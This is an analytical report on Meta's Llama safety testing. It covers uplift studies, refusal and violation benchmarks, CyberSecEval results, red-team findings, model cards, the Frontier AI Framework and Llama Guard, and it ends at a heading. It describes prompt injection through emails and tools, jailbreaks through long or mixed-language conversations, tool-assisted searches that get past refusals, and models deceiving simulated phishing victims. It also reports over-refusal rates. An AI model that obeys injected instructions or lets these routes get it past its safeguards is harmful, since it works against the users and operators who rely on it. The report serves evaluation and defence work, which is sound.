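Newer models do seem to be part of it. The same table that lists Anthropic's null result for Claude 3 gives uplift ratios of 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, but without a significance test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported an even larger effect in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible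 protocol for recreating a virus with models as they were with the internet alone.

For cyberattacks, a closer comparison is *Beyond Automation*, in which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for penetration testing, the authorised search for ways into a computer network. They matched the participants in pairs by experience. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use an AI coding agent, while the other worked without any language model. Each participant spent eight hours on a copy of the same network. Nobody did the task twice, so practice could not favour either side.

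The people with the agent produced more valid findings and reached more of the network. They also went outside the authorised targets more often, and someone working without AI got the highest individual score. The agent never gained a foothold on the internal machines when it ran on its own.

None of this proves that Llama 3.1 gave Meta's volunteers more help than the study detected. Yu and colleagues used a 2026 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside a coding tool, whereas Meta's volunteers had to copy text between a chat window and the practice machine. But people who download Llama can build such tools around it. Wan and colleagues cite work by Google researchers in which better tooling raised models' scores on an earlier version of Meta's security tests up to 20-fold.

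## Red-teaming and safety benchmarks in the Llama 3.1 paper

The uplift studies were a small part of Meta's safety testing for Llama 3.1. For most of the testing, Meta gave the model thousands of prompts and counted the bad answers. The Llama 3.1 paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), also covers cybersecurity tests and red-teaming.

### How Meta built its benchmarks

Meta wrote its own tests because it found that public ones such as ToxiGen, which it had used for Llama 2, covered too little and often had nothing on newer abilities like web search. It modelled the risk categories on a list from MLCommons, an industry group that develops standard AI tests. For each category, people wrote adversarial prompts, which try to get a harmful answer, and borderline prompts, which look suspicious but have a safe and helpful answer. One borderline prompt asks how to steal the spotlight from a best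 friend. Each language or capability had more than 4,000 prompts across the two types. For Llama 2, Meta had used about 2,000 hostile prompts in all.

Meta measured the violation rate on the adversarial prompts and the false refusal rate on the borderline ones. Neither rate is useful alone, because a model can avoid all violations by refusing every prompt, or all false refusals by answering every prompt.

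Suppose a developer is choosing between two hypothetical models, one cautious and one permissive, for one of two products. The first product is a general chatbot that gets 100 adversarial and 2,000 borderline messages a day. The second is a service that attracts troublemakers and gets 2,000 adversarial and 100 borderline messages a day.

| Invented example | Cautious model | Permissive model |
|---|---|---|
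| Violation rate | 2% | 6% |
| False refusal rate | 30% | 8% |
| General chatbot: harmful answers a day | 2 | 6 |
| General chatbot: wrong refusals a day | 600 | 160 |
| Troubled service: harmful answers a day | 40 | 120 |
| Troubled service: wrong refusals a day | 30 | 8 |

In the general chatbot, the cautious model prevents four harmful answers but adds 440 refusals, or 110 for each harmful answer prevented. In the troubled service, it prevents 80 harmful answers and adds only 22 refusals. The better choice also depends on how serious the harm is. Annoying 110 users may be justified to withhold help with a weapon, but not to block a rude joke.

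Developers can shift a model along this trade-off by adding a filter. When Llama Guard 3 checked both prompts and answers, the 405-billion-parameter model's violations in English fell by 86% and its false refusals rose by 102%. These are relative changes, so if they applied to the permissive model above, its violation rate would fall from 6% to about 0.8% and its false refusal rate would double to about 16%.

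### Results that outsiders cannot check

Meta published the two rates for Llama 3.1 only as charts, so readers have to estimate the numbers. The charts compare the 405B model, with and without Llama Guard, with up to three unnamed competitors. Two were complete systems that Meta accessed over the internet, and the third was an open model that Meta ran itself.

According to Meta, the 405B model with the filter was at least as safe as the two hosted systems in every supported language, with a competitive false refusal rate. Without the filter, it broke the rules much less often than the open model but refused more harmless requests. In tests with long documents and long conversation histories, it broke the rules less often than one hosted system and refused fewer harmless requests. It was also safer than the other hosted system but refused more harmless requests. In the web search tests, Meta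 compared it with only one competitor.

In a footnote, Meta says it hides the competitors' names because outsiders cannot reproduce the figures. This is considerate towards companies that could not contest a bad score, but it also means readers can't tell whether Llama beat a leading model or a weak one. Meta later changed its practice, and its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), on a successor to Llama, gives scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by name, including on private tests.

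A more serious problem is that Meta used these benchmarks to develop Llama, whereas the competing models were developed without them. When Meta trained Llama in a new language, for example, it kept adding safety data while monitoring both rates. Meta also wrote the policy that defined a violation, as it had for Llama 2, and it does not explain who or what graded the answers. The comparison probably favors Llama, though nobody outside Meta can tell by how much.

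The charts also cover the 405B model, which most developers don't use. At full precision it does not fit on a single machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors, so many people use the 8B or 70B version instead. Meta found that smaller models need a larger proportion of safety data and that balancing the two rates is harder for them, but it gives no comparable results for the 8B model.

Meta published figures for memorisation, meaning how often a base model continues a passage from its training data word for word. For short English passages, the rate was 1.13% for the 405B model and 0.60% for the 70B, compared with 0.47% for Llama 2 70B. The newer 70B model's rate is more than a quarter higher than its predecessor's, though Meta calls the rates roughly on par at equivalent size.

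### The cybersecurity tests

Meta tested for cyber risks with CyberSecEval, its own benchmark suite, which anyone can download and run. The first version was used to test seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families. According to *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), these models suggested vulnerable code in 30% of cases on average and complied with 53% of requests to assist in cyberattacks. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) added tests of prompt injection and code-interpreter abuse. The third version came out with Llama 3.1.

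| Test of Llama 3.1 | 405B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections that succeeded | 21.7% | Chart only |
| Malicious code-interpreter requests obeyed | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Phishing attempts judged successful | 14% | 24% |
| Autonomous attacks that gained access | 0 of 23 runs | 0 of 20 runs |

In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text the model is handling, such as an email, and the model follows them instead of its owner's rules. Wan and colleagues used 251 hand-picked cases, so 21.7% is about 54 of them. On average, Llama was more susceptible than GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro but less susceptible than the open model Mixtral. Attacks in the earlier suite had succeeded 26% to 41% of the time on every model, so the weakness was industry-wide. The test allowed only one try per case, and a persistent attacker would presumably do better.

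A code interpreter lets a model run the programs it writes. The test measures how often the model complies when a user plainly wants to use the interpreter to attack the computer it runs on. Meta's main paper reports that the 405B model complied 10.4% of the time and calls the model "particularly susceptible", while Wan and colleagues report 1%, close to GPT-4 Turbo's 0.8%. Neither paper explains the gap. Meta's later reports sort the answers to this test into harmless, potentially malicious and extremely malicious, so the two papers may have used different cut-offs. The higher figure is the safer one to plan for when deciding how strongly to isolate the interpreter.

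Wan and colleagues also found that the 405B model wrote insecure code in 30.55% of tests when completing programs and 38.57% when writing them from a description. They used a scanner to identify insecure code. When they checked it by hand, they found that 96% of its alarms were correct, but it caught only 79% of the insecure code. If those rates hold for Llama's answers, the true figure for completions would be closer to 37%. *Rethinking CyberSecEval*, an outside critique by Hariharan, Majid and colleagues, also finds that the suite's main drawbacks are in how it detects insecure code.

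### A Llama deceiving a Llama

The phishing test used simulated victims. A language model invented detailed profiles of them, and Llama 3.1 70B played each victim in a conversation. The model under test tried to persuade the victim to do something unsafe, such as opening a malicious attachment, and Llama 3.1 70B also judged whether the attempt had worked. Wan and colleagues ran 250 cases per model, using helpful-only versions of Llama so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

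The 14% and 24% are therefore the rates at which Llama 70B judged that a victim, also simulated by Llama 70B, had been deceived. The simulated victim could be easier or harder to deceive than a person, because it has no money to lose and no colleague to ask, and training may have made it agreeable. Using the same model as the judge makes this worse, because its mistakes will tend to match the victim's. If a style of message works on Llama 70B but on few humans, the victim will give in and the judge will count a success.

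This set-up might also explain why the smaller model beat the larger one by ten percentage points, a gap that is unlikely to be chance with 250 attempts each. The victim and the judge shared the 70B attacker's language patterns, which could have given it an advantage. However, the Llama judge rated GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen 2 above both Llama models, which is some evidence against a large effect.

Wan and colleagues compared the judge's scores with those of four people who rated ten cases without knowing which model had written them. The correlation was 0.89, which is high, but correlation shows only that the scores rise and fall together. A judge that rated every attempt a full point too high could still have a correlation of 1. The human graders also rated how persuasive the attempts were, rather than being persuaded by them. The test is therefore reasonable evidence for ranking models but poor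 evidence of how many people would fall for a message. Wan and colleagues accept that it is only approximate and suggest improving it with a panel of different judge models.

### The failed autonomous attacks

In the last test, the models had to attack, without human help, a Windows machine with known weaknesses by issuing commands from a second machine. Both were good at finding the services running on the target and moderately good at spotting weaknesses, but every attempt to exploit one failed.

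Twenty-odd failures are better evidence that a model cannot break in reliably than that it cannot break in occasionally. A model that succeeded one time in ten would still fail 23 times in a row about 9% of the time. Wan and colleagues report 85 runs, which would be stronger evidence, but they do not explain why that number differs from the 43 in the main paper. They used simple prompting, and acknowledge that someone who fine-tuned the model or built better tools around it might do better.

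### What the red team found

Meta's red team included specialists in cybersecurity, attacks on machine-learning systems, responsible AI, and integrity (combating abuse of online platforms). Other members knew the languages and content problems of particular countries. Experts from inside and outside Meta helped define the risks.

The red team found that long conversations produced more harmful answers than single questions, and that the model had trouble recovering once it had started to break the rules. Conversations that mixed languages were riskier than those in one language. Less common languages were also riskier because the model had received little safety training in them, though its answers were often too poor to help an attacker much. Tools added further risk, and in some cases testers got the model to carry out a search that it would normally have refused.

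Meta says less about what it fixed. It notes that several attacks in English kept working from one version of the model to the next. It also notes that some of the tool problems appeared in early versions, which suggests but doesn't establish that Meta had solved them by release. On child safety, Meta describes how experts ran their sessions and used them to expand the benchmarks, but it reports no findings.

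This list of weaknesses is broader than the one for Llama 2, which had no tools and which Meta examined only for harmful output in English. Meta disclosed the size of the Llama 2 team and how far the rate of successful attacks on the 7B model had fallen. For Llama 3.1, it gives no headcount, total hours or attack success rates before and after the fixes, and it names no outside tester. It reports that long conversations are dangerous but not how much they increase the risk.

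### Whether to publish known weaknesses

Meta can't repair downloaded copies of Llama 3.1, so attackers may still be able to exploit any weakness Meta describes. By contrast, Meta hosts Muse Spark itself. Outside testers found a handful of ways around that model's safeguards, and Meta blocked most of them in its Meta AI product before launch, according to its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*.

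That is the main argument for disclosing little. Meta now accepts a version of it for hosted models. The Muse Spark 1.1 report omits some details of the model's chemical and biological safeguards because disclosing them would weaken the protection. Researchers who studied GPT-4 exploiting known software flaws also withheld their prompts and test sets for ethical reasons, according to Wan and colleagues.

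The argument is weaker than it looks for open weights, though. Secrecy does little against someone who has downloaded Llama, since they can remove its refusals instead of finding a clever prompt. It matters more for products that other companies have built on Llama, where an attacker can send messages but cannot access the weights. A published weakness could help that attacker, but it could also help the company, which may not otherwise know to limit the length of conversations or screen incoming documents.

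Meta's defences will not stop every attack. Prompt Guard, a filter released with Llama 3.1, caught 71.4% of the prompt injections hidden in outside material in the company's own test. A developer who knows the failure rate can at least decide not to give the model access to private email. Attackers can find many of these weaknesses on their own, and Meta's testers used some attacks that were already public.

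Wan and colleagues released all the automated parts of their tests so that others could check the results and track new models over time. Cybench, a set of challenges from hacking competitions, comes with its code and full records of the test runs, although its creators acknowledge that attackers could use hacking agents too. Developers can also train on public tests, deliberately or not, which makes the scores much less meaningful.

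On balance, the case for publishing success rates and general categories is strong, and the case for publishing working attacks against weights that nobody can withdraw is much weaker. The red-team section of the Llama 3.1 paper does nearly the reverse, describing several methods of attack but giving no success rates. In 2026 Meta promised that its new safety reports would cover where its evaluations fell short and how it closed the gaps. Developers who build on Llama would have benefited from that information more than those who build on Muse, because they have to fix the gaps themselves.

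### CyberSecEval in 2025 and 2026

Meta turned towards defence with the fourth version of CyberSecEval, in April 2025. It added AutoPatchBench, which tests whether a model can repair 136 real bugs that automated testing found by feeding programs random input (Meta, 2025). On an easier set of 113 bugs, models produced a patch that stopped the original crash about 60% of the time, but they produced one that passed further checks for only 5% to 11% of the bugs. Security experts accepted only five of the 12 Llama 4 Maverick patches that passed every automated check.

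In September 2025, *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali et al., 2025) extended the suite to the work of security teams overwhelmed by alerts. Meta developed the new tests with the security company CrowdStrike. Cyber Security News reported that models were roughly 15% to 28% accurate at analysing malicious software and 43% to 53% accurate at interpreting reports about attackers.

Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4*, an adaptation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, had eight working tasks in April 2026. Its developers left out their versions of the autonomous-attack and patching tests because the first only simulated the target's responses and the second could not confirm that a patch worked. In their phishing test, they used a model that was not among the attackers as both victim and judge.

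Meta still uses CyberSecEval to check for insecure code and interpreter abuse. In April 2026, the benchmark's scanner flagged 38.0% of Muse Spark's code completions as insecure, compared with 30.55% for Llama 3.1 405B, and 30.5% of the code it wrote from descriptions, compared with 38.57% for Llama. For Muse Spark 1.1, in July, the shares fell to 28.7% and 22.7%. The comparison with Llama is rough because Meta has changed the scanner since Llama 3.1. Meta also warns that the test covers only short snippets, while models now write whole programs over many steps.

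Meta now measures hacking ability with harder tests from other groups. In July 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of Cybench's challenges on the first attempt. It also reproduced 59.0% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, which uses real open-source software. In ten simulated network attacks, it gained a foothold in six and completed one, succeeding in one of 20 attempts. Llama 3.1 had failed to get into a single machine two years earlier. Meta could no longer rule out that its newest model posed a high cyber risk without safeguards.

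## Model cards from Llama 3 to Llama 4 and Meta's release thresholds

After the Llama 3.1 paper, the model card became the main public account of safety testing for each Llama release. In the cards, Meta singles out three "critical risks": CBRNE (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials), child safety, and cyberattacks. Meta ran new tests for some releases and relied on old ones for others.

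| Release | CBRNE | Cyberattacks | Child safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | New uplift study, no result in the card | New studies, no result in the card | New expert red-teaming, no result |
| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | Llama 3.1 tests | Llama 3.1 tests | No new work described |
| Llama 3.2, 11B and 90B (images) | New evaluations, increase "unlikely" | Llama 3.1 tests | No new work described |
| Llama 3.3 | No known study of its own | No known study of its own | No known study of its own |
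| Llama 4 | New evaluations, no result | New tests, one-sentence conclusion | Wider benchmarks, no result |

Meta says that, as part of this work, it held new red-teaming sessions on child safety for Llama 3 in April 2024. These covered the extra languages in the model's training. Meta says it also began trying with Llama 3 to reduce refusals of harmless prompts and improve the tone of the remaining refusals.

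For Llama 3.1, readers could find the missing conclusions in the paper or in Meta's release-day blog post, *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024). Meta wrote in the post that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in attackers' abilities, which is more careful than the paper's "insignificant uplift". When discussing the weapons study there, Meta mentioned only attackers with low or moderate skill.

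### Relying on old results for Llama 3.2 and 3.3

In *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, the model card for both the 1B and 3B models, Meta argues that its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 also apply to these models because they are "smaller and less capable derivatives". It makes a similar argument about hacking. Benchmark scores support the claim that the models are less capable. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 1B chat model scored 49.3% and the 3B model 63.4%, compared with 69.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. Meta ran the weapons study on the far stronger 70B and 405B models, so if those gave attackers no dangerous help, the smaller models are unlikely to. However, if the study was too small to detect some risk, relying on it for the smaller models could miss that risk too.

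The argument works for abilities but not for refusals. In the same card, Meta warns that systems using smaller models have "a different alignment profile and safety/helpfulness tradeoff". It expects developers to run these models on devices such as phones, which have little room for a separate filter, and recommends a 1B version of Llama Guard. Developers would therefore want to know how often the small models break the rules without a filter, but Meta gives neither a violation rate nor a false refusal rate.

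Meta ran new tests for weapons risks on the larger Llama 3.2 models, which accept images. *Llama 3.2 11B Vision* (2024) reports "additional targeted evaluations" and concludes that the ability to understand images was unlikely to have increased the model's scientific capabilities. This was sensible to check, since someone could photograph a failed experiment and ask the model what went wrong. But Meta doesn't describe the evaluations or give any scores.

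For cyberattacks, Meta again relied on its Llama 3.1 testing because vision is not "generally germane to cyber uplift". That is plausible for breaking into computers, but images open another route for prompt injections. Meta had released a test of image-based injections in July 2024, but the vision card has no score for it.

Meta's *Connect 2024* (2024), a blog post about the same release, adds that the company extended its earlier safety tests to images, including tests for violent crime, child sexual exploitation, CBRNE and privacy. The child safety paragraph in the vision card is identical to the one in the text-only models' card, and the newest sessions it mentions are from Llama 3, so the card alone does not show whether Meta tested child safety with images.

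Meta is not known to have run a weapons or hacking study on Llama 3.3 alone. If it relied on the Llama 3.1 results here too, it had less reason to than with the 1B and 3B models, because Llama 3.3 was smaller than the 405B model but not clearly less capable. Meta later compared the two in the Llama 4 card, which the *Meta Transparency Report* from CRFM, a Stanford University research centre, quotes at length. Llama 3.3 scored 50.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, against 49.0% for the 405B model, and 33.3% against 27.7% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The science scores are too close to justify repeating an expensive weapons study, but a programming score a fifth higher was a good reason to rerun at least the automated hacking tests, especially as many more people can afford to run Llama 3.3, a 70B model.

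### The Llama 4 card

Meta could not have relied on safety tests of earlier models for Llama 4, which was more capable. Maverick, the larger of the two Llama 4 models, scored 69.8% on GPQA Diamond and 43.4% on LiveCodeBench, well above every earlier Llama in Meta's comparison. Meta ran new safety tests on Llama 4 but published very little of what it found.

Under the heading CBRNE, Meta writes that it used "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" to assess whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help someone plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack, but it does not report the results. It also no longer uses the term "uplift testing", which appears in the Llama 3.2 cards. The new evaluations may have been sets of questions for the model, with no human participants, though Meta's wording would also fit tests with participants. Although the heading includes radiological, nuclear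 and explosive materials, Meta describes tests of the model's usefulness to attackers only for chemical and biological weapons. The other testing it mentions looked for breaches of its content policies.

The child safety section is somewhat more detailed than before, but again gives no results. Meta filtered the training data, had experts assess the trained model, and used their findings to guide further fine-tuning and red-teaming. It also extended its benchmarks to more languages and to prompts with several images.

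Meta explains its cyber tests in the most detail. It first identified which abilities a model would need to automate attacks or make human attackers faster or more skilled. It then tested Llama 4 and competing models on challenges it had built to measure those abilities. The challenges covered automating cyberattacks, finding and exploiting software flaws, and automating other harmful work. Meta concludes that Llama 4 models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes".

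That sentence is the only conclusion in the card for any of the three critical risks. Meta gives no scores, does not name the competing models, and does not say how hard the challenges were. "Catastrophic" is also a high threshold, and a model could make ordinary ransomware attacks cheaper and more common without reaching it.

Meta also writes that it cut refusals of harmless prompts and removed preachy language from the model's answers. Without a violation rate, readers can't tell whether Llama 4 got better at recognising harmless prompts or just answered more prompts overall, including harmful ones.

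Meta discloses more about training data in the Llama 4 card. It states that it trained the model partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant. Meta had excluded its own users' data from Llama 2.

Readers who found the Llama 3.1 model card too thin could consult the paper. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, although two months before the release it had said in its Frontier AI Framework that it planned to continue sharing information about its evaluations through "model cards and research papers" (Meta, 2025).

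### How the Frontier AI Framework works

Meta wrote the framework to meet a commitment it had signed in May 2024, around an AI summit in Seoul. Version 1.1 starts from six catastrophic outcomes that Meta wants to prevent. Three involve computers: an automated break-in to a well-protected company network, automated discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software, and automated fraud on a large scale. The other three involve weapons. In one, people with low or moderate skill obtain known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact. In another, highly skilled groups obtain high-impact biological weapons, and in the last, such groups develop new ones.

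For each catastrophic outcome, Meta describes at least one threat scenario, meaning an essential step toward that outcome. In one scenario, a small cell of unskilled or moderately skilled people can consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures. Meta then lists abilities a model would need in order to help, such as reproducing complete laboratory protocols or interpreting scientific images.

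Testers look for these abilities in an early version of the model. If the abilities are too weak, training continues and Meta keeps monitoring them. If they are strong enough, Meta tests whether the model would make the scenario possible and may run an uplift study. It then assigns the model to one of three levels.

| Level | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Meta can release it |
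| High | The model gives significant uplift, but not enough to carry out a scenario | Meta does not release it, limits access to a core research team, and tries to reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Meta stops development and limits access to a few experts |

Meta does not put a number on "significant". It explains in a footnote that evaluation science can't yet measure uplift definitively, so experts assess the evidence and senior managers approve the final judgement. This is reasonable given how imprecise uplift studies have been, but it means an outsider can't predict Meta's decision from a test result.

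If a model appears to reach the critical level, Meta pauses development and looks for other barriers that would stop an attacker. If it finds some, it adds them to the framework as new threat scenarios and assesses the model again, which may move it down to high. Meta has a reason to do this because each scenario covers only part of the path to a catastrophe, but the procedure also allows it to change the criteria after a model has failed the assessment.

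### Measuring risk against other models

Meta defines a model as uniquely enabling a scenario if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two companies' models could each get an attacker through the same step, neither uniquely enables the scenario.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, objected in its commentary *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* that "uniquely" was unclear. It also criticised Meta for considering only misuse by people when experts expected AI agents, which act with less supervision, to be a major trend of 2025.

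The high level has a similar weakness. Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have only existing resources, including existing AI models. For Llama 3.1, it had used a stricter baseline, the internet alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of teams complete a dangerous task using the internet, 20% using the best existing models, and 22% using a new Llama. The new model adds 17 percentage points over the internet but only two over existing models. Five releases in a row could each add two points, ten in total, without any of them looking significant.

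Comparing a model with its rivals can be justified, because withholding it achieves little if attackers can download an equally capable one. The argument is weaker when the rival model runs only on its developer's servers. In its later framework, Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute".

The framework also relies heavily on mitigations, many of which offer little protection once the weights are public. Meta's examples are fine-tuning, misuse filters, sanctions screening, geographic restrictions and staged release. A user can undo the fine-tuning, leave out the filter, and send a copy across a border. Meta says it will equip the test version with the tools an attacker might add, but it does not explicitly promise to remove the model's refusals first. It describes jailbreak attempts and other tests of its mitigations only for models it is not considering for external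 release, even though outsiders would have the least opportunity to attack those models' safeguards.

### Matching Llama 4 to a threshold

Meta released Llama 4, so if the framework applied, Meta must have placed the model at the moderate level. Meta published neither that decision nor the evidence for it.

It is unclear whether the framework applied. In the introduction, Meta says it covers models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones, but the definitions at the end include only models that exceed them. Meta did not announce whether Scout or Maverick met either definition. The most likely candidate was Behemoth, a larger model that Meta used to train the other two. Meta said Behemoth outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks.

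The cyber conclusion comes closest to a result that readers could match to a threshold. The three kinds of challenge in the Llama 4 card correspond roughly to the framework's three cyber outcomes. But the framework allows release only when a model gives no significant uplift, while Meta concludes that Llama 4 would not plausibly enable a catastrophe. Meta's claim is weaker because a model at the high level could also satisfy it. By definition, such a model helps attackers significantly but does not let them complete a scenario.

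For weapons, readers have only general science scores. Meta lists PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty among the abilities it looks for, and Maverick's score on GPQA Diamond suggests broad scientific knowledge. That score is a reason to test further, but it cannot show which risk level the model belongs to. The Llama 3.1 study cannot show this either, because it tested weaker models and provides little evidence about the highly skilled groups in two of the three weapons outcomes.

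### SaferAI's assessment

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, which works on AI risk management. They used 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta came fourth with 21%, behind Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%) and the Emirati company G42 (24%), whose framework SaferAI had helped to write. The median was 18%.

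Meta did best on threat scenarios. It scored 41% for risk modelling, the highest of the twelve, because it describes concrete ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. It also scored 75% for specifying the outcomes it considers unacceptable.

Meta did much worse on safeguards. Stelling and colleagues gave it 10% for defining how good its protections against misuse must be, because Meta says only that they should reduce risk to "moderate levels" and doesn't define "moderate". They gave its commitment to stop development 50%. The commitment is clear, but the phrase "uniquely enable" makes it depend on what other models can already do. Meta got 15% on governance, below the median of 20%, and zero for internal audit.

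Stelling and colleagues scored written promises and excluded model cards and research papers, so the missing Llama 4 results could not count against Meta. They note that AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Meta only 5% overall, well behind Google DeepMind, which scored slightly below Meta in their own ranking. They attribute such differences to the broader evidence that other assessments use, including model cards and safety research.

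### The 2025 Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, scores AI developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. Meta scored 31 in the December 2025 edition, down from 60 in the previous edition. The indicators changed between the two editions, so the scores are not directly comparable.

Meta lost some points because of how it presented its disclosures. For example, it got no points for energy use because it gave the power draw of its processors and the hours they ran, but not the total energy. Multiplying 7.38 million hours by 700 watts gives about 5,200 megawatt-hours.

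By contrast, readers cannot work out the missing safety information for themselves. Twelve consecutive indicators cover risks, safeguards and release decisions. Meta earned two of those twelve points, one for listing the risks it had considered and one for publishing its thresholds. Stanford CRFM found that Meta described a process for assessing the risk that remains after mitigation but did not disclose the results.

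Meta also got no credit for describing its safety training, because the scorers considered its statement that it used "the right level of safety data at each stage" too vague. They did not count Llama Guard 4 either, because it is a separate filter and not a change to the model.

To get the point for the effect of its safety training, Meta would have had to publish risk scores from before and after that training. The earlier score is especially useful for an open-weight model because it gives some idea of what people could get from Llama 4 after removing its refusals.

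The point for outside testing before release was easier to earn. Meta could have named its evaluators and disclosed the terms they worked under, or stated that nobody outside the company had tested the model, but it did neither.

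## The responsible use guides and what they ask of developers

Meta leaves much of the safety work to the developers who build on Llama. Its Llama 4 model card, *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E-Instruct* (2025), describes the models as "not designed to be deployed in isolation" and tells developers to put safeguards around them. Meta's responsible use guides give advice on how to do this.

### Editions from 2023 to 2025

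The first edition, a 22-page booklet for Llama 2, is dated July 2023. In it, Meta treats choosing a use, fine-tuning, filtering and user reporting as four successive stages. Meta kept this order in the 2024 editions but renamed the middle two stages "model-level alignment" and "system-level alignment".

| Edition | Model | What Meta added | What Meta dropped or softened |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | First edition | First edition |
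| August 2023 | Llama 2 and Code Llama | Advice on models that write code | Nothing of note |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 | Llama Guard 2, a standard list of hazards, the trade-off between safety and helpfulness | The statement that developers "need to ensure" their products are safe |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Tools and third-party services, more languages, Llama Guard 3, Prompt Guard, Code Shield | The description of the training data, the chapter of resources and reporting contacts |
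| September 2024 | Llama 3.2 | Images, a caution about small models, an image version of Llama Guard | Nothing of note |
| Developer Use Guide (with Llama 4, April 2025) | Llama 4 | Agents and model reasoning | "Responsible" in the title |

In 2023 Meta had no filter of its own to recommend, so it referred developers to Microsoft's content filter and a public list of offensive words, among other resources. That December it launched Purple Llama, a project that brought together Llama Guard and the CyberSecEval tests. Meta later grouped these tools under "trust and safety" and now presents them on its *Llama Protections* page.

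The July 2024 edition has the most new advice, because Llama 3.1 could search the web, run code and call outside services. Meta warns that a tool can pass a prompt injection to the model, and that the model can send a harmful command to a tool. It advises developers to vet the companies whose services they connect, check what a tool returns before users see it, and tell users when a tool contributed to an answer.

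In September Meta extended this advice to images. It told developers to block illegal images and to restrict questions that would reveal a person's identity or health when there is no legal right to that information. Its only guidance on the 1B and 3B models was that they do not suit every use and that developers should see the model card.

Meta's *Developer Use Guide* for Llama 4 promises advice on "building responsible Agents", but Meta has published more specific advice elsewhere. Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", an agent working without supervision should be able to do at most two of the following: read untrusted data, reach sensitive systems, and change things. Developers can check a design against this rule before building it, which is hard to do with most of the advice in the earlier guides.

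The change of title is weak evidence of a change in attitude, since the web page for the Llama 4 guide still has the old name at the top. A change in the text is stronger evidence. In 2023 Meta wrote that developers "will similarly need to ensure" that their products are safe, while in April 2024 it wrote that they "will have more power to ensure" this, which presents safety as an opportunity rather than a duty. But in July 2024 Meta wrote that developers "must ensure" that a model fully supports the language they use it in, and said it expects them to install safeguards suited to their tools.

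Some of what Meta dropped also reappeared on its web page *Developer use guide resources*, which contains much of the old list of testing tools and a link for reporting harmful output.

### How Llama Guard works

Llama Guard is a language model that Meta trained to classify text rather than hold a conversation. A developer's software sends it a user's prompt or the main model's answer, and it returns "safe", or "unsafe" with a code for each category of hazard it detects. In an example from NVIDIA's page on version 4, *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, a user asks how to make a bomb, and Llama Guard returns "unsafe" and "S9", the code for indiscriminate weapons.

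Version 4 has 14 categories:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
- indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, and sexual content
- defamation, privacy, intellectual property and false information about voting
- specialised financial, medical or legal advice
- abuse of a code interpreter

The first 13 types of harm come from the MLCommons list, and Meta added the last. The developer's software has to act on the label by blocking the message, replacing it with a standard reply, or sending it to a person for review.

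Developers can check prompts, answers or both. Checking prompts stops a bad request before it reaches the main model. Checking answers gives the main model a chance to respond safely to a bad request, so fewer users get a refusal. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking prompts prevented more violations than checking answers but also caused more refusals.

The versions of Llama Guard differ mainly in the input they can process. Version 2, released in April 2024, covered more hazards than the first. Version 3 added languages other than English and a check for code-interpreter abuse in July. In September, Meta released a version for images and a small one for devices such as phones. Version 4 is a single model with 12 billion parameters that handles both text and multiple images. Meta made it by cutting down Llama 4 Scout and retraining the result.

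Meta's own tests show how much version 4 misses when it checks answers:

| Material | Unsafe answers caught | Safe answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% | 3% |
| One image | 41% | 9% |
| Several images | 61% | 9% |

On English text, Llama Guard 4 catches unsafe answers at a rate four percentage points higher than version 3, and its false alarm rate is three points lower. But it still misses nearly a third of unsafe answers in English and more than half in the seven other languages it covers. Those seven don't include Arabic, Indonesian, Tagalog or Vietnamese, all of which Llama 4 supports. Meta acknowledges that attackers may be able to fool the filter, and that checking for defamation or false voting information can require current facts that the filter lacks. Meta advises developers to combine its tools with other safeguards.

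Meta announced Llama Guard 4, the filter that matches Llama 4, in *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025) on 29 April 2025, 24 days after Llama 4 became available. Meta had tested Llama 4 with Llama Guard 3. The announcement also introduced LlamaFirewall, which runs several safeguards together, and a new Prompt Guard in two sizes. The smaller one cuts delay and computing costs by up to 75%.

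Meta includes safety tools such as Llama Guard by default in its demonstration software, but a developer who starts from the weights alone has to install them. Llama Guard can therefore help a company that wants to protect its customers, but someone running a private copy of Llama to cause harm would not install it.

### A health chatbot that follows the guide

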